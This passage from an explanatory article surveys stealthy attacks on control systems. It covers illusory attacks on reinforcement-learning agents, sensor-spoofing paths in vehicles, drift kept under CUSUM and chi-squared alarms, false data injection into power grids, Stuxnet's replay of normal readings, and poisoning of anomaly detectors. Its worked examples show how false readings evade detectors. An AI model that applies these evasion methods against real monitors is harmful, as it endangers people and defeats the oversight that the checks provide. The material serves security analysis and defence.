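| None | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Always report the wrong state | 0 | 1 | No |
| Most harmful undetectable attack on a trusting agent | 1/6 | 5/6 | Yes |
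| Random reports, unrelated to the state | 4/9 | 2/3 | Yes |

No false report can push an informed agent below 2/3, because it can ignore the reports and always choose the first state.

The example also shows that stealth matters only if the victim has time to collect evidence. After one episode of the ordinary attack, the agent has a single report that could just as well be true. Over about 30 episodes, it would expect about 10 reports of "first" but see about 20, which would expose the attack fairly reliably. An attacker who needs to deceive a system only once therefore doesn't need the more demanding, undetectable version.

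### Tests against a detector and ten people

In the published version of *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer and colleagues (2024) tested *ε*-illusory attacks in four standard simulations: CartPole, the running robots Hopper and HalfCheetah, and a pendulum that the agent has to hold upright. They ran 200 episodes for each of five random starting points. The victims had learned their policies without attacks and kept them fixed during the tests.

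They first tested two defences that make a policy less sensitive to altered observations. With a budget of 0.05, randomised smoothing, which averages over randomly disturbed inputs, improved performance under attack by 61% on average, and training against an adversary improved it by 10%. With a budget of 0.2, the improvements were only 15% and 8%.

Franzmeyer and colleagues gave each victim an anomaly detector that had learned a baseline from normal runs, and tuned it to raise false alarms 3% of the time. The detector caught the older SA-MDP attacks almost every time but very rarely flagged the illusory attacks. Without a detector, the older attacks did more damage. When the researchers counted every detected attack as a failure, the older attacks scored close to zero and the illusory attacks scored higher.

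That comparison somewhat favours the illusory attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the stealth limit in each simulation to match the detector's measured sensitivity, which a real attacker could do only with a copy of the detector or a lot of practice. They also assumed that detection ends the attack's benefit, although many real systems have no safe fallback.

Ten people then watched short videos of CartPole and the pendulum. After watching a video of normal behaviour, they judged whether the system in each new video was the same. They recognised the older attacks with high accuracy but classified illusory attacks as unsuspicious almost as often as normal runs. Franzmeyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how often people flagged illusory attacks and normal runs. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence that the rates are equal, but the contrast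 with the older attacks is large enough to take seriously.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the victim cannot independently observe its rewards while under attack, and this assumption matters more outside a simulation. In the two-state example, an agent that could see its rewards would notice after a few episodes that it kept losing. A driver also receives this kind of feedback, but feedback from a collision comes too late to prevent it.

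### What researchers did next

Jain's master's thesis, *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), extended the method to two time steps in a purpose-built environment. The learned attack cut the victim's reward significantly and was difficult to detect, though a drive across town involves far more than two steps.

Attacks have also begun to use realistic images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that many defences had looked effective only because the attacks used to test them barely changed what an image meant. Its attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce false scenes that differ in meaning from the real ones but look realistic and fit the victim's history. The attack broke the existing defences it was tried against, including the most sophisticated.

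Some later work weakens the original definition of stealth. *CIVA* (2026), which covers agents that plan with a learned model of how their camera images will change, includes a version of the illusory attack for comparison. This version keeps each false image close to the one a model predicts, but it does not limit the divergence between whole histories, so a slow drift made of plausible images could still be detectable over time.

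Other research studies attacks on the agent while it learns. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) starts from the weakness of the always-wrong attacker in the two-state example, which is that a victim who knows about a deterministic attack may be able to reverse it. The paper's attacker therefore picks a false transition function at random before training, so that the victim learns little or nothing about the true one.

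They explain the idea with two opponents, A and B. B thinks there is a 50% chance that A has an unlimited air defence system, and sends small drones to find out. If A has the system, A tosses a coin to decide whether to use it against the drones. If A does not, A tosses a coin to decide whether to borrow one. Either way, B meets air defences half the time, so its estimate stays at 50% even if it knows A's strategy.

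Lu and colleagues also prove that the victim's expected loss is at least *c* × *P*ₑ. Here *P*ₑ is the probability that the victim's best guess at the true transition function is wrong, and *c* is the smallest loss from following any policy other than the right one. A second inequality gives a lower limit for *P*ₑ based on how uncertain the victim remains. For the drones, that limit is about 0.23, but B's guess is wrong half the time, so the guaranteed minimum understates the harm.

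The attacker doesn't need to know the true transition function. It can relabel the states at random and keep the same relabelling throughout training. The attack is "invincible" only in the sense that the victim cannot avoid some loss if all its evidence passes through the attacker and each possible world calls for a different policy. The proof does not cover a victim with even one honest source of evidence.

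*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025) examines an attacker who changes the agent's actions instead of its observations. In some MDPs, this attacker can lower the average reward without ever being detected, even by a defender with unlimited data. When the defender has limited data, the attacker has more freedom and can do more harm, which again favours quick attacks.

### Seven paths through a vehicle

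In all these models, false data enter only at the input to the policy. A real vehicle has many inputs and processes them in several stages before it acts. In *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2023) reviewed 71 papers on self-driving cars, drones and automated warehouse vehicles, covering six types of sensor. They distinguish the vehicle's own state, such as its speed and position, from the state of its surroundings. They also distinguish the long-term plan, such as a route, from the decision about what to do next. On this basis they identify seven paths through which false sensor data can affect the vehicle's actions.

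| Path | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A false state of the vehicle upsets its control directly | False motion data bring down a drone |
| 2 | A false state of the vehicle changes its next decision | A drone lands because it places itself in a no-fly zone |
| 3 | A false state of the vehicle changes its long-term plan | Small, continuous position errors lead a car to the wrong destination |
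| 4 | A false picture of the surroundings changes the next decision | A car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there |
| 5 | A false picture of the surroundings changes the long-term plan | A false voice command gives a vehicle a new destination |
| 6 | Path 1 distorts what another sensor records, which leads to path 4 | False motion data trigger a camera correction that blurs the image, and the car misidentifies an object |
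| 7 | A false position changes what the vehicle looks for, which leads to path 4 | A car confuses one traffic light with another |

Paths 6 and 7 are the hardest to fit into a budget on observations. In path 6, the attacker never touches the camera, which receives real light from the scene. A defence that checks only the camera would detect a blurred image and might attribute the blur to the weather.

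Xu and colleagues then traced the possible routes from each sensor through each function to an action. They found 103 possible spoofing attacks, of which earlier researchers had demonstrated 26. The other 77 are mostly predictions. Xu and colleagues consider most of these easy to carry out with known techniques, but they tested their own two new methods on recorded driving data and in a simulator, not on moving vehicles.

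### Ways in beyond the observation channel

Many sensors respond to more than the quantity they are supposed to measure, and physical attacks exploit this. Sound at the right frequency makes the tiny moving parts of a motion sensor resonate, so it registers movement that never happened. Microphones can convert ultrasound, which people cannot hear, into a signal that speech recognition accepts as a command. Projected light can mislead cameras, as stickers can, and the false laser returns described earlier can mislead lidars.

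Attackers can also exploit radio signals in a similar way. Xu and colleagues attribute GPS's vulnerability to its lack of signal authentication, which lets a stronger counterfeit signal displace the real one. Radar is also vulnerable to false signals, and in both cases the attacker can be outside the vehicle.

The review covers only attacks on sensors. It leaves out software flaws, networks inside the vehicle, communication protocols and backdoors hidden in neural networks. A list of attack points should also include maps, clocks and messages from other machines.

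A self-driving car's map shows things the car has not sensed yet, such as a junction beyond the next bend. If an attacker removes the junction from the stored map, every sensor remains accurate, but a car that relies on the map to decide where to look for traffic lights may look too late. In MDP terms, the attacker has corrupted the agent's model of the world but not its observations.

The models also assume that every observation has a correct step number. A real vehicle has to combine readings from several sensors, each with its own timestamp. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, a clock error of 0.1 seconds misplaces a stationary object by 2 metres and an oncoming car at the same speed by 4 metres. Satellite signals carry both the time and the data used to calculate position, so one counterfeit signal can corrupt both.

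Cars and roadside equipment can also send each other warnings about hazards they have detected. A digital signature proves which device sent a message but not that the message is true, so someone who controls a legitimate device can sign a false report that the road is clear. A POMDP treats such a message as a noisy reading of the world, even though the sender may have an interest in the outcome.

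Software gives an attacker the widest choice of targets. Malicious code can change the readings (as in the attack on OpenPilot), the policy, the commands to the brakes or the logs that investigators read afterwards. Attacking through retraining is slower, but the effects can last longer because an attacker who supplies some of the data can shift what a detector learns to treat as normal.

### Powers that real attackers lack

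The models also exaggerate what attackers can do. The attacker in *Illusory Attacks* sees the true state at every step, replaces the victim's observations instantly and knows the simulation's transition function. It also practises against an unchanging copy of the victim until its attack works. Xu and colleagues describe a much weaker attacker, who cannot access the vehicle, install software or alter settings, and can only change the surroundings or interfere with the sensors from outside.

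An attacker who shines a laser at a passing car would struggle to keep deceiving it, because they have to follow a moving target and can falsify only the part of the lidar scan that the beam reaches. If the car uses sensor fusion, the false scan must also stay consistent with the camera and radar data as the car turns and brakes.

Making an attack harder to detect reduces the damage it does in realistic simulations as well. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested attacks on agents that manage electricity use. An attack small enough to pass a statistical test for altered data did correspondingly less damage, and a different test of the changes between consecutive readings might still have detected it. According to the paper, an attacker with full knowledge of the victim's model also has to be well resourced.

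Researchers have begun to remove some of these advantages. The attacker in *WMAttack* (2026) can alter camera images but not the environment, the rewards, the policy or the training data. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reduces how much the attacker needs to know about the target. Its attacker has never seen the victim's software and learns only from recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the victim. During the attack, however, it has the same access as before, reading each observation and altering it just before it reaches the policy.

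A system can remain vulnerable even when an attacker is denied an unrealistic power. According to *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), earlier attacks on training relied on rewards far outside the range the environment could produce, and they failed once researchers enforced that range. The paper presents an attack that stays within the range and still succeeds 100% of the time in several environments, but the attacker must be able to rewrite training data.

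Simulations also give defenders an unrealistic advantage. CartPole follows a few known equations, so a detector can recognise any movement that violates them. Traffic has no such equations, so a false record of a truck's movements only has to look plausible.

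## False readings small enough to pass an alarm

An alarm that monitors residuals has to allow for noise and for flaws in the model that predicts the readings. An attacker who keeps every false reading within that allowance can move the situation estimate a long way without setting off the alarm.

### How a filter predicts and corrects

The prediction usually comes from a filter, which updates its estimate in three steps whenever a reading arrives. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, write them as follows for a linear system:

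1. Predict the new state from the last estimate *x̂* and the last command *u*: prediction = *Ax̂* + *Bu*.
2. Subtract the reading the filter expected from the reading *y* that arrived: residual *r* = *y* − *C* × prediction.
3. Correct the estimate by a share of the residual: new *x̂* = prediction + *Kr*.

Here *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how commands change it, and *C* how the sensors measure it. The gain *K* sets how far each reading moves the estimate. A Kalman filter computes the gain from the noise levels, so a noisy sensor gets a small gain. If a filter tracks position with a gain of 0.05, each reading moves the estimate 5% of the way from the predicted position to the measured one.

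When the readings are untampered and the model is accurate, the residuals are only noise and average zero. The chi-squared test is applied separately at each time step. With one sensor, it divides the residual by its normal standard deviation *σ* and raises an alarm if the square, (*r*/*σ*)², exceeds a threshold. With several sensors, it similarly combines their residuals into one number, allowing for correlations between them.

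The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) is designed to catch errors that are small but persistent. It keeps a running sum *S* of how far the residuals exceed an allowance *b*:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*r*ₖ| − *b*)

The alarm sounds when the sum *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*, and *S* then resets to zero. Some versions use the squared residual instead of its absolute value.

Both tests have to tolerate some error because noise alone occasionally produces a large residual. A sensor that takes ten readings a second delivers 36,000 an hour, so limiting a chi-squared test to about one false alarm an hour means accepting residuals of up to 4.2 standard deviations. In a CUSUM, the allowance has to exceed the average size of a residual in normal operation, or the sum would climb to the threshold without any attack. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure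 for choosing the CUSUM threshold for a desired false-alarm rate.

### A drift that the alarm never counts

Suppose a filter with a gain of 0.05 updates its estimate of a vehicle's position ten times a second. The filter has the exact velocity, the sensor has no noise, and the CUSUM allowance is 0.25 metres. The attacker sends readings that are always 0.2 metres ahead of the filter's prediction. Each reading moves the estimate forward by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 metres, so the estimate drifts by 0.1 metres per second.

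| Time | Error in the false reading | Residual | Error in the estimate | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.01 m | 0 |
| 1 s | 0.29 m | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0 |
| 3 s | 0.49 m | 0.20 m | 0.30 m | 0 |
| 9 s | 1.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.90 m | 0 |

The CUSUM stays at zero because each residual is 0.05 metres below the allowance. After nine seconds the reading is more than a metre wrong, but the prediction has moved almost as far. An error of 0.9 metres along a motorway rarely matters. If the same filter tracked a car's sideways position, the controller would keep the false estimate in the middle of the lane while the car moved 0.9 metres to one side. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres on each side, so it would cross the lane line.

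The attacker has to keep increasing the error in the readings. If the error stayed at 0.2 metres, the estimate would approach the false reading, the residual would shrink, and the total error would never exceed 0.2 metres. Adding all 0.9 metres at once would raise the CUSUM to 0.65 metres on the first reading.

The drift speed is the gain times the residual times the update rate, so the fastest drift this CUSUM never counts is 0.05 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.125 metres per second. An attacker can also use up the threshold once. After *n* readings without an alarm, the error is at most *K*(*nb* + *τ*), where *K* is the gain, *b* the allowance and *τ* the threshold. With a threshold of 1 metre, the limit after nine seconds is about 1.18 metres, of which the threshold contributes only 5 centimetres. Against a long attack, reducing the allowance therefore helps much more than reducing the threshold.

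Stopping the attack can also expose the attacker. If honest readings return after nine seconds, the first residual is 0.9 metres in the other direction, and the CUSUM passes 1 metre at the second reading. To avoid this alarm, the attacker has to remove the error as slowly as they added it, or continue until the last safe moment has passed.

### What noise changes

A designer with a noise-free sensor and an exact model could set the allowance for error to zero and catch this attack at the first false reading. Khazraei and Pajic (2022) point out in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* that any small change to the readings of a completely deterministic system is detectable in theory. Noise forces the designer to allow for some error, and the attacker can hide false readings within that allowance.

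Noise also makes the attack less predictable. Suppose normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and so an average size of about 0.16 metres. If the attacker shifts them all by 0.2 metres, the average size rises to about 0.23 metres. This is still below the allowance, so the CUSUM has no steady upward trend. But it now reaches the threshold by chance more often, and an operator who tracks the alarm rate might notice.

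An attacker who can calculate the filter's prediction and overwrite the readings has more control. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which never exceed the detector's threshold, from hidden attacks, which set off alarms exactly as often as noise normally does. A zero-alarm attack can look suspicious on a system that usually has a few false alarms, because those alarms stop. The alarm rate does not reflect the size of each residual, so a hidden attack can do unlimited damage unless the designer adds other checks. With a gain of 0.05, a single reading 20 metres off moves the estimate by a metre and counts as one ordinary false alarm.

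A "stealthy" attack is therefore one that keeps a specified detector from raising an alarm more often than it would by chance. Another detector may still catch it. In the drift example, all 90 residuals are positive, whereas ordinary noise would make about half of them negative. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) uses such non-random patterns to detect attacks that pass a CUSUM. The attacker could respond by alternating residuals of +0.24 and −0.04 metres, which would balance the signs but halve the drift to 0.05 metres per second.

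### False data that fit a power grid

In some systems, an attacker can add a large error without changing the residual at all. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for a standard method of monitoring electricity networks. A control centre collects meter readings *z* and uses them to estimate state variables *x*, such as the voltage angles at different points in the grid. The two are related by

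*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where the matrix *H* describes the network and *e* is meter error. There are usually more meters than state variables, so the readings partly check one another. The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that fits them best and raises an alarm if the overall size of the residual *z* − *Hx̂* exceeds a threshold.

The attacker picks any error *c* for the estimate and adds *Hc* to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

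(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the same as before. A small example has two state variables with true values of 5 and 3. Three equally accurate meters measure the first variable, the second variable and the difference between them.

| Readings | Best-fitting estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 (honest) | 5 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 8, 3, 2 (one meter falsified) | 7 and 4 | 1, −1, −1 |
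| 8, 3, 5 (two meters falsified consistently) | 8 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

No threshold helps here, however low, because the third set of readings is exactly what accurate meters would show if the first variable were 8. The attacker also doesn't need to build up the error slowly, because this method calculates each estimate from current readings alone.

In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually had to falsify only 10 meters to give one state variable a chosen false value, because the attacker only has to alter the meters whose readings depend on that variable. When the available meters don't allow a perfect match, the attacker can also use the small error that the alarm tolerates.

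The attack is difficult to carry out because the attacker needs the current layout of the grid, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures and is normally available only in well-protected control centres. Many of the meters are also in secured substations. The proof uses a simplified linear model of power flow that becomes inaccurate for large grids, and Liu and colleagues accept that experienced operators might notice something wrong. The result is strong evidence that a small residual does not prove the readings true, but weaker evidence that an outsider could mislead a real control room.

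### Which systems can be driven furthest

In a moving system, the damage from a small residual depends on how an uncorrected deviation changes over time. Suppose an attacker again holds the residual at 0.2 metres, and the filter has a gain of 0.05 and updates ten times a second.

| A deviation left alone | Error in the estimate after 9 s | Error after 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 2% per update | 0.42 m | 0.50 m |
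| Stays the same | 0.90 m | 3.0 m |
| Grows by 2% per update | 2.5 m | 190 m |

Sui and colleagues call an attack stealthy if its effect on the residual stays within some limit, and strictly stealthy if it has no effect on the residual, as in the grid example. They call a linear system vulnerable if a stealthy attack can increase the error indefinitely. By these definitions, the first system is safe and the other two are vulnerable.

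Khazraei and Pajic extended the analysis to nonlinear systems and to every possible detector. They proved that an attacker who falsifies all the sensor readings can drive a system as far from safety as they like, with an arbitrarily small chance of detection, if two conditions hold. Trajectories from different starting points must converge quickly when the controller is running, and nearby trajectories must move apart when there is no feedback. A pendulum balanced upright on a motor meets both conditions, and so do many aircraft, because designers sometimes make them unstable to improve their manoeuvrability.

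As in the illusory attacks described earlier, the controller receives readings from a simulation. Here, the simulation is of a second pendulum that starts in a very slightly different position from the real one. After a moment, its readings are almost identical to those from normal operation. The real pendulum receives the same motor commands, but they are slightly wrong for its actual position. Because the real pendulum is unstable, the difference between the two positions grows until it falls.

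In Khazraei and Pajic's simulation, the safe range was 60 degrees either side of upright. The pendulum itself left this range and fell over, while the distribution of the residuals looked the same as before the attack. A smaller initial difference makes the attack harder to detect but slower. In a linear system that updates ten times a second and where deviations grow by 2% per update, a starting difference one tenth as large delays the same harm by about 12 seconds.

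The theorem assumes a very powerful attacker who falsifies every sensor's readings, has an exact model of the system and can read its true state. For a linear system, the attacker does not need the true state and may need only some of the sensors. The two conditions are sufficient for an attack on a nonlinear system but may not be necessary, so a system that does not meet them may still be vulnerable.

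### Drones and rovers that leave their course

Real detectors often tolerate much more than sensor noise. In *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020) tested attacks on eight drones and rovers, three real and five simulated. Two types of detector monitored each vehicle by adding up the differences between its predicted and actual behaviour over a few seconds. The predictions were poor during some manoeuvres, so the detectors needed high thresholds to avoid constant false alarms.

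False sensor data that stayed below the alarm thresholds pushed vehicles 8 to 15 metres off course on missions of 35 to 50 metres. On simulated missions of 5 kilometres, the deviation reached 160 metres, or about 3% of the distance, compared with 20 to 30% on many of the short missions.

The timing of an attack made a large difference because the predictions were especially poor when a drone changed flight modes, for example from steady flight to landing. Attacks at those moments crashed real drones in 8 of 15 missions and simulated ones in 24 of 30. In another attack, Dash and colleagues delayed genuine readings in short bursts, which made missions 30 to 68% longer.

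The attacker in these experiments could replace software libraries on the vehicle and observe five to seven missions to learn the detector's limits. Such access is much harder to get than a position near the flight path. A better model also reduced the attack's effect. When Dash and colleagues simulated a rover with a much tighter published threshold, the attack moved it only 4 metres off course in a 50-metre mission. Some attacks on drones failed because the drone overshot its path and its built-in safety system forced it to land.

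### A gyroscope error that fusion corrects late

Sensor fusion should expose a false reading by comparing it with other sensors' readings, but some comparisons take time. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim studied this delay in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots. A drone's gyroscope measures how fast it is rotating. Its readings go straight to the controller that keeps the drone level, while the fusion filter estimates their constant error (bias) more slowly.

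The gyroscope is the only sensor on the drone that measures rotation speed directly. A false gyroscope reading first tilts the drone, the tilt makes it accelerate sideways, and the acceleration gradually changes its position. The filter can only then compare the movement with satellite positions and infer that the gyroscope is wrong. Accelerometer errors are easier to find because the filter can compare its measurements with changes in satellite-measured velocity.

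Han and Kim measured the difference on a simulated hovering drone, running 50 trials for each sensor. They scaled the two false biases to have about the same physical effect during the first second.

| | Gyroscope bias | Accelerometer bias |
|---|---|---|
| Time before fusion starts to correct it | 2.46 s | 0.14 s |
| Average peak deviation | 404.5 m | 2.2 m |
| Time to peak deviation | 49 s | 3 s |

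Both drones received genuine satellite positions throughout (spoofing those signals is a separate attack). Uncorrupted data therefore limits the harm only if the filter can use it soon enough. The 2.46 seconds cover only the time until correction begins, and the drone keeps drifting long afterwards.

The filter eventually learns a constant bias and cancels it, as in the drift example, so Han and Kim used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to keep changing the bias. It steered simulated drones from 220 metres away into a target area with a 10-metre radius in 85.1% of 1,200 trials. A fixed bias aimed at the target never succeeded, and one recalculated every second from the drone's position and heading succeeded in 20.8% of trials.

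In a separate test of only 24 trials, a detector that checked whether the drone's movements matched its commands flagged 5 of the 21 successful attacks (23.8%). The autopilot's own safety modes came on in about a fifth of the main trials but switched off after 2.1 seconds on average.

Han and Kim also made seven outdoor flights with real drones, starting about 52 metres from the centre of the target area. In every flight, the drone entered the area, after 13.7 seconds on average. The researchers added the bias through the drone's radio link instead of using sound or a laser, and took their observations from the drone's own sensors. The flights confirm that a real drone responds as the simulation predicted, but they do not test whether an attacker on the ground could create such a precise bias and track the drone well enough to steer it.

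### Stuxnet and the replay of normal readings

The best-known attack of this kind outside a laboratory used Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes its two attack routines. The later, simpler one changed the speed of the centrifuges. The earlier one aimed to damage them by raising the gas pressure inside, which required defeating the system that protected them.

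The centrifuges at Natanz broke down often, so the plant's protection system closed valves around any that vibrated and let the rest keep running. Closing many valves could raise the pressure in the remaining centrifuges. A pressure sensor in each group therefore triggered an exhaust valve when the pressure became too high.

Stuxnet's code sat between the controller's legitimate program and the sensors and valves. It passed signals through normally until the attack began. Then it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop, so the control room's screens showed a normal process while the real one changed. According to the magazine Communications of the ACM, the replay kept the plant's operators unaware of what was happening.

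A replay produces small residuals as long as the process is supposed to be steady. But the recording does not respond to commands, so if an operator opens a valve, the displayed pressure stays the same and no longer matches the model's prediction. A 21-second loop also repeats its noise exactly, which a real sensor would not do. Illusory attacks avoid both problems.

The Natanz plant was unreliable, which helped hide the attack just as noise hides a small false reading. Langner notes that the plant's screens routinely showed isolated centrifuges, so a few more would not have looked like sabotage. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, and that most of this was for the pressure routine, which required a working copy of a group of centrifuges with real uranium gas.

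Stuxnet proves that someone built and released such an attack, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm the attack did. Langner describes the outcome as unclear because nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The problems that inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

### When patience helps an attacker

Tiwari's *Attacking a Feedback Controller* tests whether an attacker should always start with small false readings and wait, as these cases might suggest. It uses software to search a mathematical model of adaptive cruise control for any sequence of events that leads to a crash. The attacker falsifies the following car's speed reading in two phases. The error is small enough to pass for noise in the stealth phase and can be larger in the open phase.

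Without a stealth phase, the search found no crash when the error was limited to 2.1 m/s, but at 2.2 m/s a crash was possible within six seconds. The controller was most vulnerable just after it was switched on. If the attacker waited two seconds before interfering, the error had to be larger than 2.6 m/s to cause a crash in under six seconds.

A stealth phase with errors of up to 1 m/s gave the attacker almost no advantage. The longer it lasted, the longer the open attack then took, much as if the attacker had done nothing during it. With errors of up to 2 m/s, extending the stealth phase from two to four seconds shortened the open attack, but extending it further made the attack slower again. An error of 2 m/s is close to the 2.1 m/s limit Tiwari suggests for a safety monitor.

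The controller's formula explains why small errors had so little effect. The controller aims for a gap of 10 metres plus one metre for each metre per second of the car's speed. If the speed reading is too low by a constant *c*, in metres per second, the gap eventually settles 4*c* metres shorter. At 20 m/s, an error of 1 m/s reduces the gap from 30 to 26 metres, where it stays. The attacker in this model falsifies only the speed, so the controller still has an uncorrupted measurement of the gap.

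Tiwari also limits the difference between the false reading and the truth. The drift example limits only the difference between the reading and the filter's prediction, so the total error can keep growing. To enforce Tiwari's limit, a monitor would need another source for the true speed, such as a sensor the attacker does not control. The study searched one simplified model in two-second steps and does not show that slow attacks fail in general.

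Adding error slowly helps an attacker when errors persist or grow, when the alarm compares each reading with an estimate the attacker has already shifted, and when no uncorrupted sensor corrects that estimate in time. It also takes time. In the earlier braking example, the car approaching a stationary obstacle has a safety margin of 6.7 metres. If the attacker added 0.1 metres of error per second, using up that margin would take 67 seconds, so the deception would have to begin about 1.4 kilometres from the obstacle, well beyond the range of ordinary car sensors. A car following a truck, however, may stay behind it for an hour. With the same filter and no uncorrupted source for the distance, an attacker could reduce a 40-metre gap to 10 metres in five minutes.

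## Poisoning what a system learns as normal

An attacker who hides false readings within an alarm's allowance has to stay within it for the whole attack, which limits how fast the error can grow. Data poisoning can remove that limit. Many alarms compare new readings with a baseline, a learned picture of normal data, which engineers keep updating with recent readings. An attacker who supplies some of those readings can first shift the baseline to include dangerous values. The harmful part of the attack comes later, when even a large false reading does not trigger the alarm.

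Engineers update baselines because normal conditions change. Network traffic varies with the time of day, and a boiler burns differently when its fuel changes. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a case in which a detector trained on data from an industrial testbed became useless on later data from the same testbed, until researchers retrained it. According to *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012), such updates use new data without any verification. An attacker can therefore corrupt the training set by sending data that the system will add to it, without breaking into the stored copy.

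A common precaution is to update the baseline only with readings that don't set off the alarm. This forces the attacker to move the baseline in small steps, but each accepted step allows a slightly more extreme reading to be accepted next.

### An alarm that follows the attacker

Suppose an alarm monitors the pressure in a tank. It keeps a running mean, which starts at 100 units, and sounds when a reading is more than 10 units away from it. Each daily reading has a weight of 0.05:

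new mean = old mean + 0.05 × (reading − old mean)

If an attacker who controls the feed always sends the current mean plus 9, the alarm never sounds and the mean rises by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 units a day.

| Day | Running mean | Highest reading accepted | Would a reading of 100 sound the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | No |
| 20 | 109 | 119 | No |
| 50 | 122.5 | 132.5 | Yes |
| 100 | 145 | 155 | Yes |

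If the tank becomes dangerous at 140 units, the original alarm would have given plenty of warning. After 100 days, a true reading of 140 is only 5 units from the mean, so the attacker can stop falsifying the feed once the real pressure reaches 140. Stopping earlier is risky because, from day 23, a true reading of 100 is more than 10 units below the mean and would sound the alarm.

The attack is much less effective if half the readings are genuine and stay at 100. When the mean reaches 109, each genuine reading lowers it by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 units, and each false reading raises it by the same amount. The mean therefore settles near 109, and the alarm still sounds well before the pressure becomes dangerous.

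### How far an attacker can drag a centre

Kloft and Laskov analysed the same attack on a more general detector, the centroid detector. It represents each observation, such as a web request, as a point with many coordinates. It computes the centre *c* of *n* normal points and raises an alarm if a new point is further from *c* than a fixed radius *r*. The running mean above is a centroid detector with one coordinate, a radius of 10 and *n* = 20, since each reading has a weight of 1/20.

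To move the centre as fast as possible, the attacker places each false point on the straight line towards the target, at the edge of the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov (2010), an earlier version of the paper, measures progress as the distance *D* that the centre has moved, in radii. If the detector gives every new point the same weight, each false point adds 1/*n*, so after *i* points

*D* = *i*/*n*

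The number of readings an attacker needs grows only in proportion to how far they move the mean. In the tank example, moving it by 45 units, or 4.5 radii, takes 4.5 × 20 = 90 readings at the edge of the accepted range.

A detector that remembers everything is much harder to move, because each new point has less weight than the one before. The distance then grows roughly as

*D* ≈ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

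and the same 4.5 radii take about 1,800 daily readings, or nearly five years. Nelson and Joseph had shown in 2006 that the effort grows exponentially in this case. Kloft and Laskov point out the drawback, which is that such a detector also adapts poorly to legitimate changes, the reason for updating it in the first place.

Detectors with a limited memory also differ in which readings they discard. If the tank alarm averages exactly the last 20 readings, the genuine ones drop out one at a time until only false ones remain. The attacker who sends the mean plus 9 then raises the mean by about 0.86 units a day in the long run, almost twice as fast as before.

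All these figures assume that the attacker controls every reading. Kloft and Laskov proved that if the attacker supplies only a fixed share of the data, there can be a strict limit on how far the centre moves, however long the attack lasts. The balance in the tank example shows how such a limit arises. If the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the readings, always at the edge of the accepted range, the push and the pull are equal when the mean has moved by

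*r* × *ν*/(1 − *ν*)

With a radius of 10, that is 1.1 units for a share of 10%, 3.3 units for 25% and 10 units for 50%.

This limit holds only if no honest reading sets off the alarm, an assumption that Kloft and Laskov call somewhat unrealistic and later drop. Suppose the honest pressure readings vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 2. When the system's mean reaches 108, about 16% of the honest readings are more than 10 units below it. These readings set off the alarm, so the system leaves them out of the update and they no longer pull the mean back. An attacker who supplies half the readings can then push the mean past 109 and keep going. But at 108 the alarm is already going off for about one honest reading in six, which an operator should notice. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second constraint, a maximum rate of false alarms that the attack may cause.

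They assume that the attacker knows the trained model exactly. They consider this reasonable for a network detector, because anyone who can eavesdrop on the protected traffic can collect nearly the same training data. The results of their tests with real web traffic and real exploits closely matched the calculated limits.

### When the system also learns its tolerance

Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed because a learned radius would give the attacker a second target. To see how serious this could be, suppose the tank alarm's tolerance starts at 10 units and is set at three times the running standard deviation of the readings, with each new reading again given a weight of 0.05.

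The attacker alternates between readings above and below the mean, each differing from it by 90% of the current tolerance. The mean hardly moves, but each reading increases the tolerance by about 15%. After 12 readings, the mean is about 99 and the tolerance about 52 units. The alarm now accepts a reading of 145, whereas dragging the mean to 145 took 100 days. A single reading can also move the mean by up to 2.6 units, compared with 0.5 at the start.

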